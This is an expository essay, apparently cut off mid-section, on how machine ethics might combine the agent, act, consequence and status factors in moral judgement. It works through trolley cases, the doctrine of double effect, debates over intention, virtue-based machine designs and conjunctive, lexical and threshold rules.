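# Combining agent, act and consequence factors in machine ethical judgement

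## What are the factors, and how do trolley cases pull them apart?

Machine ethics is the part of AI ethics that tries to make machines themselves behave morally, rather than setting rules for the people who build and use them. It is needed wherever a machine chooses between options that matter to someone. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, mentions a medicine dispenser that holds too little of a drug for two patients, a rescue robot that must put one victim before another, and a care robot whose patient wants something other than the best care. Whoever programs such a machine has to decide which considerations it should respond to and what it should do when they conflict.

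### Four factors

Four factors come up repeatedly in this work. The agent factor is the character, motive or intention of whoever performs the act. If two nephews visit their sick aunt, one out of affection and the other in the hope of inheriting her money, most people think less of the second, though both do the same thing. The act factor is what kind of act it is, whatever its results. Someone who pretends to be ill to get out of a party has told a lie, even if the host never finds out and enjoys the evening more without them. The consequence factor covers the good and bad results, either the actual ones or those a person could expect beforehand. A walker who leaves a farm gate open does no harm if the field is empty, but a lot if cattle get out onto the road.

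The last factor, the status of the affected, is anything that strengthens or weakens the claim of a being affected by the act. A driver who would brake sharply for a child, at some risk to the car behind, may reasonably not do so for a pigeon. Conduct can also change status, so a man bruised in a fight he started has less to complain about than a bystander bruised in the same fight.

Each of the three best-known schools of moral theory centres on one of the first three factors. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome, deontologists by whether it conforms to a moral rule or duty, and virtue ethicists by whether a person of good character would do it. Dignum matches the schools to consequences, actions and motives respectively, but the match is rough, since she also says that Kant, the standard example of a deontologist, held that motives make an action right or wrong. The Agent-Deed-Consequence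 (ADC) model of Dubljević and Racine, a theory of how people make moral judgements, uses the same three-part division.

All three schools have to consider the status of those affected. A consequentialist has to say whose good counts and for how much. A deontologist has to say who holds rights and whether anyone can forfeit them, and a virtue ethicist has to say to whom a virtuous person owes justice or kindness.

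### The switch and the footbridge

In ordinary life the factors tend to occur together, as when a malicious person does something forbidden and the results are bad. Philosophers therefore invent cases in which one factor changes while the others stay the same. The most famous are the trolley cases, which began as a digression in an essay on abortion.

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a narrow track where five men are working to another where one man is working. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit, and he can stop them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while they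 are appalled by the judge's plan.

The doctrine of double effect would explain the contrast, since it holds that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect when it would not be as an intended end or means. Foot had once found the doctrine convincing but now preferred another explanation. People have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to help them, and the negative duty is generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would have to injure someone to bring aid. Foot tested the two explanations on a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that our judgements in these cases depend mostly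 on the distinction between injuring and aiding, and much less on intention.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this answer by changing who acts. In the switch case, the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to the switch. If she does nothing, she lets five people die, but if she throws the switch, she kills one. Foot's distinction seems to require her to leave the switch alone, yet Thomson thought she may throw it. In the footbridge case, a passer-by is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. If she shoved him, he would fall in front of the trolley and his body would stop it. Everyone Thomson had asked about this case said the shove was impermissible.

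The switch and footbridge cases differ in the act but not in the consequences, the motive or the status of the victim. In both, one person dies and five live, the agent wants to save the five, and the victim did nothing to bring the danger about. Thomson located the difference in the means. Both agents redirect a threat from five people to one, but the agent on the bridge does so by shoving a man, which infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. Turning a trolley onto a side track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. If the trolley somehow missed the workman, he would have no grievance. Wobbling the handrail so that the man falls would not avoid the problem, she argued, because the means include everything the agent has to bring about for the plan to work, including toppling him.

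The bridge and switch cases differ in what the agent intends as well as in the act, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the act. The agent on the bridge needs the heavy man's body to save the five, whereas the agent at the switch does not need the workman. Thomson separated the two factors with a variant in which the side track loops back to the main line and the workman's bulk stops the trolley before it reaches the five. The agent now needs the victim but still only throws a switch. Thomson judged this permissible because she thought an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference, but she admitted that some people feel more uneasy about it than about the original switch case. Readers who share that unease have some reason to think that intention partly explains why the bridge and switch cases seem different.

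### One tram case and four changes

A single story can include all four factors. A controller stands on a footbridge over a tramline, beside a lever. An empty tram without brakes is heading for five people who cannot get clear. The lever would send it onto a side track, where one person cannot get clear either. The controller knows all of this for certain. In the base version, the controller wants to save the five, and the one is a bystander. Other versions can change four facts.

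| What changes | Base version | Altered versions | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's aim | To save the five | To kill the one, whom the controller hates | Agent |
| How the one dies | The diverted tram hits him | The controller pushes him off the bridge into the tram's path | Act |
| How many the controller saves | Five | One, or fifty | Consequence |
| Who dies | A bystander | The saboteur who released the tram, or a dog | Status of the affected |

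Two aims, two means, three numbers and three victims make 36 versions of the trolley case, assuming that a pushed dog could stop a tram. A rule for combining the factors must give a verdict on each, including the one in which a hateful controller saves fifty people by pushing the saboteur.

The saboteur and the dog both belong under status, but they test different things. The saboteur's death is as large a loss of life as the bystander's, but he may have lost some of his claim against being the one who dies. Foot allowed for this when she remarked that it may matter whether the victim is uninvolved in the threatened disaster. Thomson imagined five gangsters in workmen's clothing who have tied the lone workman to the side track in the hope that someone will turn the trolley onto him. The dog has forfeited nothing, but its death may be a smaller loss, in which case the difference could equally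 be classed under consequences.

Philosophers disagree even about how much the number saved matters. Foot took it as obvious that a doctor with one large dose of a scarce drug should give a fifth of it to each of five patients and let a sixth, who needs it all, die. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*. She argued that giving the whole dose to the sixth patient would wrong none of the other five, because their only claim was that the drug should not go to waste, and it did not. She granted that larger numbers are a good reason to choose one way, but denied that a person who ignores that reason acts badly.

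The story also makes the outcomes artificially certain. As Foot pointed out, a real workman might find a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survive, and the driver would not then kill him, whereas the judge needs his victim to die. Fixing the outcomes in advance keeps people from mistaking differences in probability for differences in the act.

### Choosing an act, judging an act, judging a person

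The controller at the lever has to choose what to do. An inspector who reads the log the next morning has to judge whether the controller's action was permissible. The employer, who must decide whether to keep the controller in the post, is judging character. These judgements can differ. If the controller diverts the tram out of hatred and five people live, the inspector may find no fault with the diversion while the employer wants to dismiss the controller.

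Permissibility is a property of the act, and Foot distinguished it from wickedness. She described merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and gravediggers who passed on the same oil to get more orders for graves. Only the gravediggers aimed at the deaths, but both groups are murderers. A believer in double effect need not think either group worse, because the doctrine concerns only which acts are permissible.

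Thomson distinguished choosing an act from ranking acts. In her example, a surgeon has poisoned five patients for their money, repents, and can now save them only by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs. If the surgeon doesn't operate, he will have murdered five people, which is worse than killing one. It is still impermissible for him to operate. So a machine that ranked completed acts perfectly could choose wrongly in the surgeon's place.

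"Agent" is also ambiguous when a machine is involved. Dignum describes a range of arrangements. At one end is an artificial moral agent, which evaluates its own decisions in moral terms. In another arrangement, which she calls a "guardian angel", the system supervises what a human does.

If software replaces the controller, the machine is the agent, and its motive is unclear. It might be the objective its programmers gave it or the purpose of the company that installed it. Dignum wants the chain of responsibility to run back from the system's decision to its users, owners, manufacturers and developers. If the software instead monitors a human controller and can lock the lever, the human is the agent, and the software would have to infer the hatred from evidence. Both systems could be called "a machine that takes the agent into account", but they are quite different, and a claim about one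 may be false of the other.

### Are trolley cases any use for machines?

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers have misused these cases as benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of data together with a measure of how well a system performs on it. His main example uses data from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that asked people whom a driverless car should spare. A system scores well when its choices match those of the average respondent. The score therefore measures agreement with the people surveyed, and LaCroix calls it a category mistake to read it as a measure of how ethical the system is. He argues that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Philosophers vary the details until intuitions shift and then look for an explanation of the shift, so the most that anyone can conclude is what accounts for certain intuitions, if people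 have them. He particularly worries that companies might call a vehicle ethical because it had passed a set of trolley problems.

"No right answer by design" overstates it. Thomson found the driver and footbridge cases useful because nearly everybody agreed on the answer to each, and the puzzle was why the two answers differed. But her later change of mind supports LaCroix's main point. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reports that by 2008 she had decided that a bystander may not turn the trolley, so a benchmark built on her 1985 verdict would have marked her later one as an error. Her argument, as Oxford University Press summarises it for students, gives the bystander a third option, which is to turn the trolley onto herself. Morality does not require her to die for the five. Since she may refuse to sacrifice herself, she may not sacrifice the workman instead, and this holds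 even when she does not have the third option.

The best defence of trolley cases is Keeling's (2019) *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, which predates LaCroix's paper and responds to different critics. They had objected that vehicles will hardly ever meet such dilemmas, and that real collisions involve risk, whereas trolley cases assume certainty. Keeling replied to the first objection by comparing trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes fairly well how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in real gases, even though no gas is ideal. Trolley cases could likewise show how the permissibility of an act depends on its other properties.

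To answer the second objection he wrote out the standard model of choice under risk. A vehicle does not know which of several possible states of the world, ω₁ to ωₙ, is the actual one. It gives each a degree of belief cr(ωᵢ). A given action would lead to outcome xᵢ in state ωᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. The vehicle should take the action with the largest value of

Σᵢ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

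The formula represents risk through its probability term, cr. Trolley cases bear only on u, the value assigned to outcomes, which must be specified before anyone can calculate expected value. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough that u can depend on whether the vehicle killed a pedestrian or allowed one to die, so the formula can include the act factor as well as the consequences.

On this view, trolley cases can refute proposals about what belongs in u. One such proposal is that a vehicle need only minimise harm. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car could brake, in which case the crowd would die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which would kill him but deflect the skid. If only harm matters, the car must accelerate, which Keeling finds too demanding to believe. He concedes that trolley cases are a poor basis for collision algorithms, because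 such algorithms assume knowledge that a vehicle will not have and explicit rules that engineers mostly do not use. He wants to draw from the cases an account of what makes an act right, which engineers can consult as they design. He does not expect the vehicle to deliberate with it.

Keeling and LaCroix agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither would build a vehicle to solve trolley problems, and LaCroix's objection to scoring a vehicle on them doesn't apply to Keeling's use of them. They disagree about what intuitions show. Keeling treats the common reaction to the surgeon or the motorcyclist as evidence that something besides harm matters morally, while LaCroix treats it as primarily a fact about the people who have the reaction. Keeling's comparison with gases is also weaker than he suggests, because physicists can check the ideal gas law against measurements of real gases, but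 no instrument measures permissibility. His argument further assumes that a property that matters in a simplified case matters in much the same way in a more complicated one. That assumption can fail if the factors interact, so that the moral weight of a push depends on who is being pushed and why.

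## Does the agent's character or intention change what may be done?

In one version of the tram case, the man on the side track is the controller's enemy, and she diverts the tram to kill him. The five people on the main line still live, and only her aim has changed. If her aim can make the diversion impermissible, a rule for judging acts has to include the agent factor. Otherwise, the factor belongs only in judgements of people, and a machine choosing between acts could leave it out.

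### Double effect, condition by condition

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known defence of the view that intention matters to permissibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker while intending only to save their own life, as long as they use no more violence than they need. Later Catholic writers turned this into a test. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect, provided that all of the following hold:

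- The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The person has a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

| Condition | Switch, to save the five | Footbridge, to save the five | Switch, to kill an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in itself | Met: she moves a lever | Disputed: she pushes a man, or she kills one | Met |
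| Intention | Met: she only foresees the death | Not met: she wants the tram to hit him | Not met: his death is her aim |
| Means | Met: the five are safe once the tram turns | Not met: his body stops the tram | Met |
| Proportion | Met: five lives for one | Met | Met |

In the footbridge case, the intention and means conditions both fail, so we cannot tell from that case which of them matters. We can separate them with the case in which a hateful controller's enemy is on the side track. She meets every condition except the one about intention, so anyone who accepts Mangan's list must conclude that she may not throw the switch, although a colleague with a kinder aim may.

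The footbridge column is open to doubt. The controller needs a heavy body in the tram's path, but she does not need the man to die, and she could truthfully say that she would be delighted if he got up unhurt. If she only foresees his death as a result of using his body, the push seems to satisfy the conditions on intention and means after all. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has clearly solved it.

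Warren Quinn tried to get round the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement. The push counts as this "direct agency" whether or not the plan needs a death. Diverting the tram to save the five doesn't, because the man on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue. Quinn also gave up the absolute ban. He thought direct agency needs a larger benefit to justify it, so on his version it might be permissible to push a man to save fifty people but not to save five.

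People's moral verdict on an act may also affect what they think the agent intended. Joshua Knobe's experiments in the 2000s found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who steers a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Someone might say that he intended the workman's death, but that a bystander who diverts a trolley to save five people only foresees a death. Yet the death is no more useful to the man who saves the flower than to the bystander. If disapproval affects judgements of intention in this way, they are not an independent input to the verdict. Anyone who labels cases for a machine by asking people what the agent intended may then be collecting moral verdicts without realising it.

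### Why Thomson and Scanlon leave intention out

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, rejected the basic premise of the doctrine of double effect. She imagined a wartime pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. A believer in the doctrine would have to reply that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. Thomson found it absurd that the pilot should decide what he may do by "looking inward" for his intention. It would be just as strange if the controller asked her supervisor whether to throw the switch, and the supervisor asked how she felt about the man on the side track.

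Thomson's other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife dead sooner and buys what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought that he may obviously give it to her, since she needs it to live, even though he would be gravely at fault. She concluded that neither a person's intention nor their being at fault is relevant to whether they may do something. She suspected that people who disagree think of morality as a set of instructions for being a good person, so that anyone who breaches it shows themselves to be a bad one.

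The five people on the main line are in the position of Alfred's wife. If the controller's hatred makes the diversion impermissible, morality seems to require her to let them die because her motives are bad. Thomson made a similar point about a doctor who dislikes her patient and would relish giving him a lethal but permissible dose of painkiller. She thought it would be odd to make the patient wait for a doctor with better motives.

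Scanlon (2000), in *Intention and Permissibility*, a symposium with Jonathan Dancy, tried to explain why so many people think, mistakenly in his view, that whether an act is wrong depends on the agent's intention. He pointed out that moral principles have two uses. A person uses them to decide what to do, and a critic uses them afterwards to appraise how the person decided. Suppose I break a promise to make money. A critic can fairly complain that I treated profit as a good enough reason. But the act was wrong because I had promised, not because I wanted the money. If I had asked for advice beforehand, nobody would have given my profit motive as a reason to keep my word.

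Scanlon applied this to a harder case. A hospital has a drug that would save one patient, but if he dies, his organs will save five others. Everyone Scanlon asked thought that the staff may not withhold the drug to get his organs, although they may withhold it if five other patients need it. Under double effect, the difference would be that staff who withhold the drug to get his organs intend him to die. Scanlon instead explained it by which exceptions the duty to give aid allows. Other people's need for the drug justifies an exception, but their need for his organs does not, because each person has a special claim over their own body. An observer can apply this explanation without knowing what anyone is thinking.

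On the same reasoning, the ban on killing has an exception for turning a threat from five people towards one, and it applies whether or not the controller hates that person. Pushing someone off the footbridge would need a different exception, for using a person's body. Scanlon admitted that he could not state the limits exactly. The loop case, in which the workman's bulk stops the trolley, was difficult for him because he agreed with Thomson that throwing the switch there is permissible.

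Scanlon also allowed that intention can matter derivatively. If I tell a close friend my strategy for an election, and she secretly means to run for the same post, it is wrong of her to let me go on, because she knows I am relying on a false assumption. Similarly, patients let hospital staff do things to their bodies on the understanding that the staff are trying to make them better. Scanlon doubted that even this understanding has to mention intentions, since one can state the duty of care without them. He did not claim to have shown that intention is never basic. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he adds that an intention can also be evidence of what someone will do next, and so change the expected consequences.

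### How defenders of intention reply

In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) judged that double effect, the consensus view about forty years earlier, had become a minority position. As an editor of the journal *Ethics*, he had read submissions that dismissed it in a footnote, and he thought they were wrong.

McMahan answered the objection about looking inward by arguing that people usually have no intention to inspect until they have decided whether the act is permissible. A pilot who already plans to bomb the hospital to spread terror is instead asking whether he may drop the bombs for that reason. Thomson herself would agree that this reason does not justify killing children.

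McMahan held that Alfred may not give his wife the substance in order to kill her, but that he may give it to her with an acceptable intention, and may even be required to. Giving it to her in order to kill her does not become permissible just because that is the only intention with which he is willing to do it. McMahan conceded that Alfred's false belief complicates matters, because a man who thinks he is holding poison has no decent reason to hand it over. The tram case is a cleaner test because the controller knows that the five will live, so she has a good reason to throw the switch, whether or not she acts on it.

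Scanlon answered this sort of reply by arguing that people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason. McMahan tried to show that this claim leads to an absurd conclusion. In his example, a man could easily save a life but would gain nothing by it and doesn't care whether the victim lives. The only reason to act is one he cannot see, so on Scanlon's principle he cannot choose the rescue and cannot be required to carry it out, which is hard to believe. McMahan added that his own view demands less than Scanlon supposes, because it rules out wrongful reasons but allows those that are merely unimpressive. For example, a controller who diverts the tram because five deaths mean more paperwork than one is not admirable, but she is not pursuing anything wrongful.

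McMahan dealt with the worry about the five by separating what a person may do from what others should want that person to do. He described a commander with a just and proportionate mission and two pilots. One has good intentions but would probably be shot down or miss the target. The other would hit it, but only because he wants to destroy the hospital next door. McMahan believed the commander may send the second pilot, even though that pilot will act impermissibly. By the same reasoning, the supervisor can think the controller acts impermissibly if she throws the switch and still hope that she does.

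That is consistent, but it concedes a lot. If a verdict of "impermissible" gives other people hardly any reason to prevent the act, the verdict resembles what Thomson called fault. The disagreement still matters to the controller, who has to decide for herself, but it matters much less to onlookers.

McMahan's best argument is aimed at opponents who, like Thomson, think that killing is worse than letting die. One of their objections is that the terror bomber's victims are no worse off than the tactical bomber's, so the bomber's aim gives the victims nothing to complain about. McMahan imagined a man whose enemy is about to murder him. You could save the man only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are not required to. But suppose you shoot him yourself, to keep his organs intact for people who need transplants. This seems plainly wrong, even though he would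 have died anyway. So a fact about the agent's relation to the harm can affect permissibility even when the victim is no worse off. This removes one reason for thinking that intention could not be such a fact, though it does not prove that it is one.

McMahan also discussed the loop case. Suppose the bystander throws the switch and then finds she could free the workman before the trolley arrives. McMahan thought that she must free him, even though the five will then die. If so, it is odd to think she was allowed to send the trolley at him in the first place. People who share Thomson's intuition about the loop may not accept this, but they need to explain what the bystander should do when the workman asks her to untie him.

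Some defenders try to save the doctrine without relying on the motives of the person who acts. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, distinguishes types from tokens, roughly kinds of act from particular performances of them, and argues that Thomson and other critics misunderstood how intention enters the doctrine. On one version of double effect along these lines, whether an act is permissible depends on whether somebody could do it in the circumstances with an acceptable intention. The hateful controller may throw the switch because somebody could throw it to save the five. Pushing the man into the tram's path to stop it remains impermissible, since nobody could do that without intending to use him. This version keeps the contrast between the switch and the footbridge while agreeing with Thomson about the hateful controller. Its critics ask why a possible good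 intention should count for more than a possible bad one.

If that version is right, "intention" covers both the part the harm plays in the plan, which an observer can often work out from the situation, and what this particular person wants, which the observer may never know. Most of the appeal of double effect in trolley cases comes from the harm's part in the plan, while most of the objections concern what the person wants.

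Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, replies that the examples of people acting permissibly with bad intentions, including Thomson's and Scanlon's, contain confounding factors, and that intention matters in cases without them. Holton, in *Moral resolutions, temptation, and the doctrine of double effect*, thinks it is bad advice to tell people under temptation to look only outward. When a situation corrupts someone's judgement, they may do better to return to their earlier resolutions. A controller who hates the man on the side track might well be too quick to decide that the five cannot get clear. Her hatred would then be a reason to distrust her reading of the facts, but it would not make the act wrong in itself.

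### What a virtuous person would do

Virtue ethicists disagree about McMahan's view, although they all put the agent at the centre of morality. Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), holds that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. "Characteristically" excludes lapses, so an honest person's one lie is not right just because an honest person told it. She defines a virtue as a character trait that human beings need to live well.

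Hursthouse's definition refers to the character of an imagined virtuous person, not that of the person at the lever. If a virtuous controller would throw the switch, then the hateful controller who throws it has done the right thing, though not as a virtuous person would do it. Aristotle drew the same distinction between doing just acts and doing them in the way that just people do. Hursthouse's definition could also be read more strictly, so that what a virtuous person does includes her reasons for doing it. The hateful controller would then not have done the right thing, since no virtuous person kills out of hatred. But the looser reading is more useful to someone deciding what to do, and on that reading Hursthouse agrees with Thomson about the tram.

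Michael Slote argues in *Morals from Motives* (2001) that an act is right or wrong according to which of the agent's actual motives it expresses. On this view, the hateful controller does wrong if she diverts the tram, and also if she leaves the lever alone because she does not care about the five. She can act rightly only by finding a better motive, which brings back the dispute between Scanlon and McMahan about whether people can choose their reasons.

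Slote's view also seems too lenient on well-meaning people who do terrible things. He can reply that anyone who really cares about others tries to find out the facts, so a careless controller would not count as benevolent. This reply addresses negligence, but not the case of someone who inquires carefully and still gets it wrong. Akrout and Steinbauer (2020), in *Machine Ethics*, report that most scholars reject the idea that good motives are enough and think good intentions must be accompanied by good acts.

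Hursthouse's account has a different weakness, which matters more to an engineer. To know whether a virtuous person would push the man off the footbridge, one first has to know whether the push is unjust or callous, which was the original question. Hursthouse does derive rules from the virtues and vices, such as doing what is honest and not doing what is cruel, but a machine could follow them only if it could already recognise honesty and cruelty.

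### What could a machine's character be?

The simplest objection to judging machines by character or intention is that they have no motives to assess. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that a person may behave ethically out of personal motivation, whereas a machine's motivation to do so comes from its designers, users and regulators. They regard character-based ethics as less useful for deciding which actions a machine should take. If a program replaced the controller and preferred to kill one particular man, the hatred behind that preference would presumably come from someone other than the program.

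The objection defeats a machine version of Slote's view, because if rightness comes from motives and a machine has none, nothing it does can be right or wrong. A designer can still use Hursthouse's formula by asking what a virtuous person would do at the lever.

Others reply by defining character so that a machine could have one. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) follow Aristotle in treating virtues as dispositions acquired through habit. They set aside whether a machine's morality would be real or simulated, and are content if people cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's. They base their model on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. People's reactions, the system's review of its own past choices, and the example of morally admirable people would all influence the reward. Berberich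 and Diepold doubt that adding an ethics module to a finished machine would work, and argue that engineers should instead build a system that can form dispositions and put it where it can learn good ones.

This fits Aristotle's account of habit fairly well, but it does not show that virtue ethics suits machines better than its rivals. Berberich and Diepold concede that reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism, since both aim to maximise expected utility. They prefer virtue ethics because, they say, utilitarianism makes no provision for learning. But a utilitarian machine could learn from experience which acts have good consequences.

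Bauer (2020), in *Virtuous vs. utilitarian artificial moral agents*, argues for a "two-level" utilitarian machine over a virtue-based design by Don Howard and Ioan Muntean. The two-level machine combines established moral rules with a calculation of utility. Bauer grants that the virtue-based design has strengths, but thinks the two-level machine can capture the most important of them and has further advantages. Serafimova (2022), in *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA*, finds serious problems in both designs. Bauer was comparing designs more than working systems. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, observed that hardly anyone had tried to implement the core of virtue ethics in a machine, and offered a framework for doing so.

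These proposals are about how a machine should acquire moral competence, which is a separate question from whether it should consider anyone's motives. A machine trained on the behaviour of admirable people might throw the switch as they would without having any concept of hatred, while a utilitarian machine might watch closely for hatred because hateful people are dangerous.

The agent factor has at least two readings that an engineer could test. The first treats character as a stable pattern of behaviour. An inspector can run the same software on the same scene many times, changing only who is on the side track. If the software diverts the tram more often when the person there belongs to a particular group, it has something that works like a prejudice, whether or not it feels anything. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* treats how suitable an agent is for judgements of virtue as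 a matter of degree, on a scale modelled on the stages by which people acquire virtue. These stages involve growing sensitivity to what goes into virtuous action and control over it.

The other reading takes intention to be goal structure, meaning what the machine's objective rewards and how its plan achieves it. Thomson's test covers part of this. She wrote that a plan uses someone if it would fail were they to vanish just before the act, although she did not think that using a person is in general worse than other ways of killing a bystander. A programmer can apply the test by deleting the man from the model of the tramline and checking whether the five still live. They do in the switch case, but not in the footbridge and loop cases. Programs that check double effect use formal versions of the same idea. The test would miss a machine whose objective rewarded the man's death in the switch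 case, because deleting him would not endanger the five. The programmer therefore also has to check whether deleting him lowers the machine's score.

Such checks need an objective and a plan, and many learned systems have neither in a readable form. Akrout and Steinbauer propose using explanations to identify a machine's "intentions". The system would first explain its decision, and engineers would then include such explanations in its further training so that they help shape later decisions. A self-driving car could show its explanation to the police after a crash. Akrout and Steinbauer report no experiment, and training on explanations does not guarantee that a later explanation gives the real cause of a decision. They also point out that people are often unable to explain their own intentions.

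Neither reading makes a machine blameworthy, but both make sense of the cases in which Scanlon allowed that intention matters derivatively. A patient who lets a care robot choose her medicines does so on the understanding that it chooses them to keep her well. If its objective also rewards sales of one manufacturer's drugs, somebody has violated that understanding, and she can complain without supposing that the robot has feelings about her.

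The case changes when a human works the lever and software can only lock it. Thomson and Scanlon would have the software ignore the controller's hatred when it judges whether the diversion is permissible. McMahan would call the diversion impermissible, but his argument about the commander suggests that the software should leave the lever unlocked, since five people will die if it is locked. On either view, the hatred would still be useful as a warning. If the five climbed clear while there was still time to switch the tram back, a controller who wanted the man dead, unlike one who wanted to save the five, would not switch it back.

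## By what rules can the factors be combined?

Anyone who takes the controller's aim into account has to decide how much it matters alongside the push, the number of people on the main line and the identity of the person who dies. A good aim might make up for a bad means, or it might be that nothing can. Philosophers have proposed several rules for combining these factors, which give different verdicts even in fairly simple versions of the tram case.

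### One defect is enough

The strictest rule is conjunctive, meaning that an act passes only if it passes on every factor. In *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas judged an act by its object, end and circumstances. The object is what the act deals with, such as someone else's property, and it determines what kind of act it is. The end is what the agent wants to achieve, and the circumstances are details such as time and place. Aquinas held that an act is good without qualification only if all of these are good, quoting the theologian Dionysius: "Any single defect is a cause of badness." Giving to the poor out of vanity is therefore bad despite its good object, and stealing in order to give to the poor is bad despite its good end.

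The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* bases the morality of an act on its object, its end and its circumstances. The end belongs to the agent factor and the object to the act factor. Consequences have a smaller role, as only one of the circumstances. They can make a theft worse, if the thief takes a lot, but they cannot turn a bad act into a good one. The *Catechism* gives murder and perjury as examples of acts that are always wrong because of their object.

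Aquinas's article *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice?* also limits which consequences count. If a person foresees that evils will follow and goes ahead anyway, the act is worse, because it shows a worse will. Unforeseen results count if acts of that kind usually have them, but not if they are rare accidents. So a gift to a beggar is no worse if he unexpectedly spends it on something sinful.

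Suppose that pushing someone in front of a tram is a bad kind of act, and that killing out of hatred is a bad end. Half of the 36 versions of the tram case involve a push, and half of the others involve hatred, so the conjunctive rule condemns 27 of them before anyone has counted the survivors. Raising the number saved from five to fifty makes no difference to those 27. If we give each factor a score, with a negative number for bad and zero for indifferent, the rule is that an act passes when

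min(agent, act, consequences) ≥ 0

where "min" picks out the lowest score. The doctrine of double effect has the same form, since failing one of Mangan's conditions is enough to fail the test.

The rule's great merit is that no promised benefit, however large, can make a lie or a killing permissible. It is also easy to apply, because the evaluation can stop at the first defect. But Aquinas was asking whether an act is good, and Thomson's examples of bad motives suggest that this is not quite the same as asking whether the act is permissible.

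The rule also doesn't help when every option has a defect. If a woman has promised her spare room to each of two friends, she will break a promise whichever friend she lets in, so both choices are wrong under the rule. The rule only separates acts with no defects from acts with at least one, although Aquinas did recognise that some bad acts are worse than others. He thought that a man who steals in order to commit adultery commits two evils in one act.

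Aquinas noticed another difficulty, which affects every rule that starts from a list of factors. Someone has to decide which factor each fact belongs under before the rule can combine them. He thought that stealing from a church changes the kind of act from theft to sacrilege, rather than just adding a circumstance to the theft. The dog on the side track is a similar case, because it could go under status or under consequences.

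### Duties first, outcomes second

A lexical rule ranks the factors as a dictionary orders words, so that a lower-ranked factor matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. If duties come first and outcomes second, we can write d for how well an option respects duties and c for how good its results are. Option 1 is then better than option 2 if and only if

d₁ > d₂, or d₁ = d₂ and c₁ > c₂.

Unlike the conjunctive rule, this rule can compare options that all have defects. Breaking either promise would violate duty equally, so the woman should give the room to the friend who needs it more.

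If the controller's first duty is not to use anyone's body as a means, she may not push the man, however many people are about to die. At the lever, neither option uses anybody, so the duties are tied and she chooses the option with fewer deaths. But if her first duty is not to kill, she may not throw the lever either, and must let fifty people die to avoid killing one. The rule gives opposite answers about the lever depending on how we word the duty, which is what Foot and Thomson were arguing about.

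Risk is a worse problem for a rule that puts duties strictly first. Suppose the controller could stop the tram by dropping a crate onto the line, but there is a one-in-ten-million chance that someone is asleep inside. If avoiding even the smallest risk of violating a duty takes priority over everything else, she must leave the crate and let the five die. A driverless car under the same rule could never make a journey, because every journey carries some risk of killing somebody.

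In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney describes a common solution, which is to permit an agent to act as long as her degree of belief that she would be violating a constraint is below some threshold t. He points out that it is unclear where t comes from or why it should have one value rather than another.

### How many lives override a duty?

The legal philosopher Michael Moore proposed a different kind of threshold in a 1989 article on torture. He calls his view threshold deontology. As Alexander (2020) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, on this view nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would produce the best results. But if enough people would otherwise die, the killing or torture becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. Preventing horrors is more likely to justify it than making people who are already comfortable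 better off.

With a threshold between five and fifty, the controller may not push the man to save five people but may push him to save fifty, which is what many people would say. But the threshold has to be a specific number. If it is twenty, a controller who sees nineteen people on the main line must leave the man alone. If one more person wanders onto the track, she may push him, even though the twentieth person is no more important than the nineteenth and nothing about the man has changed.

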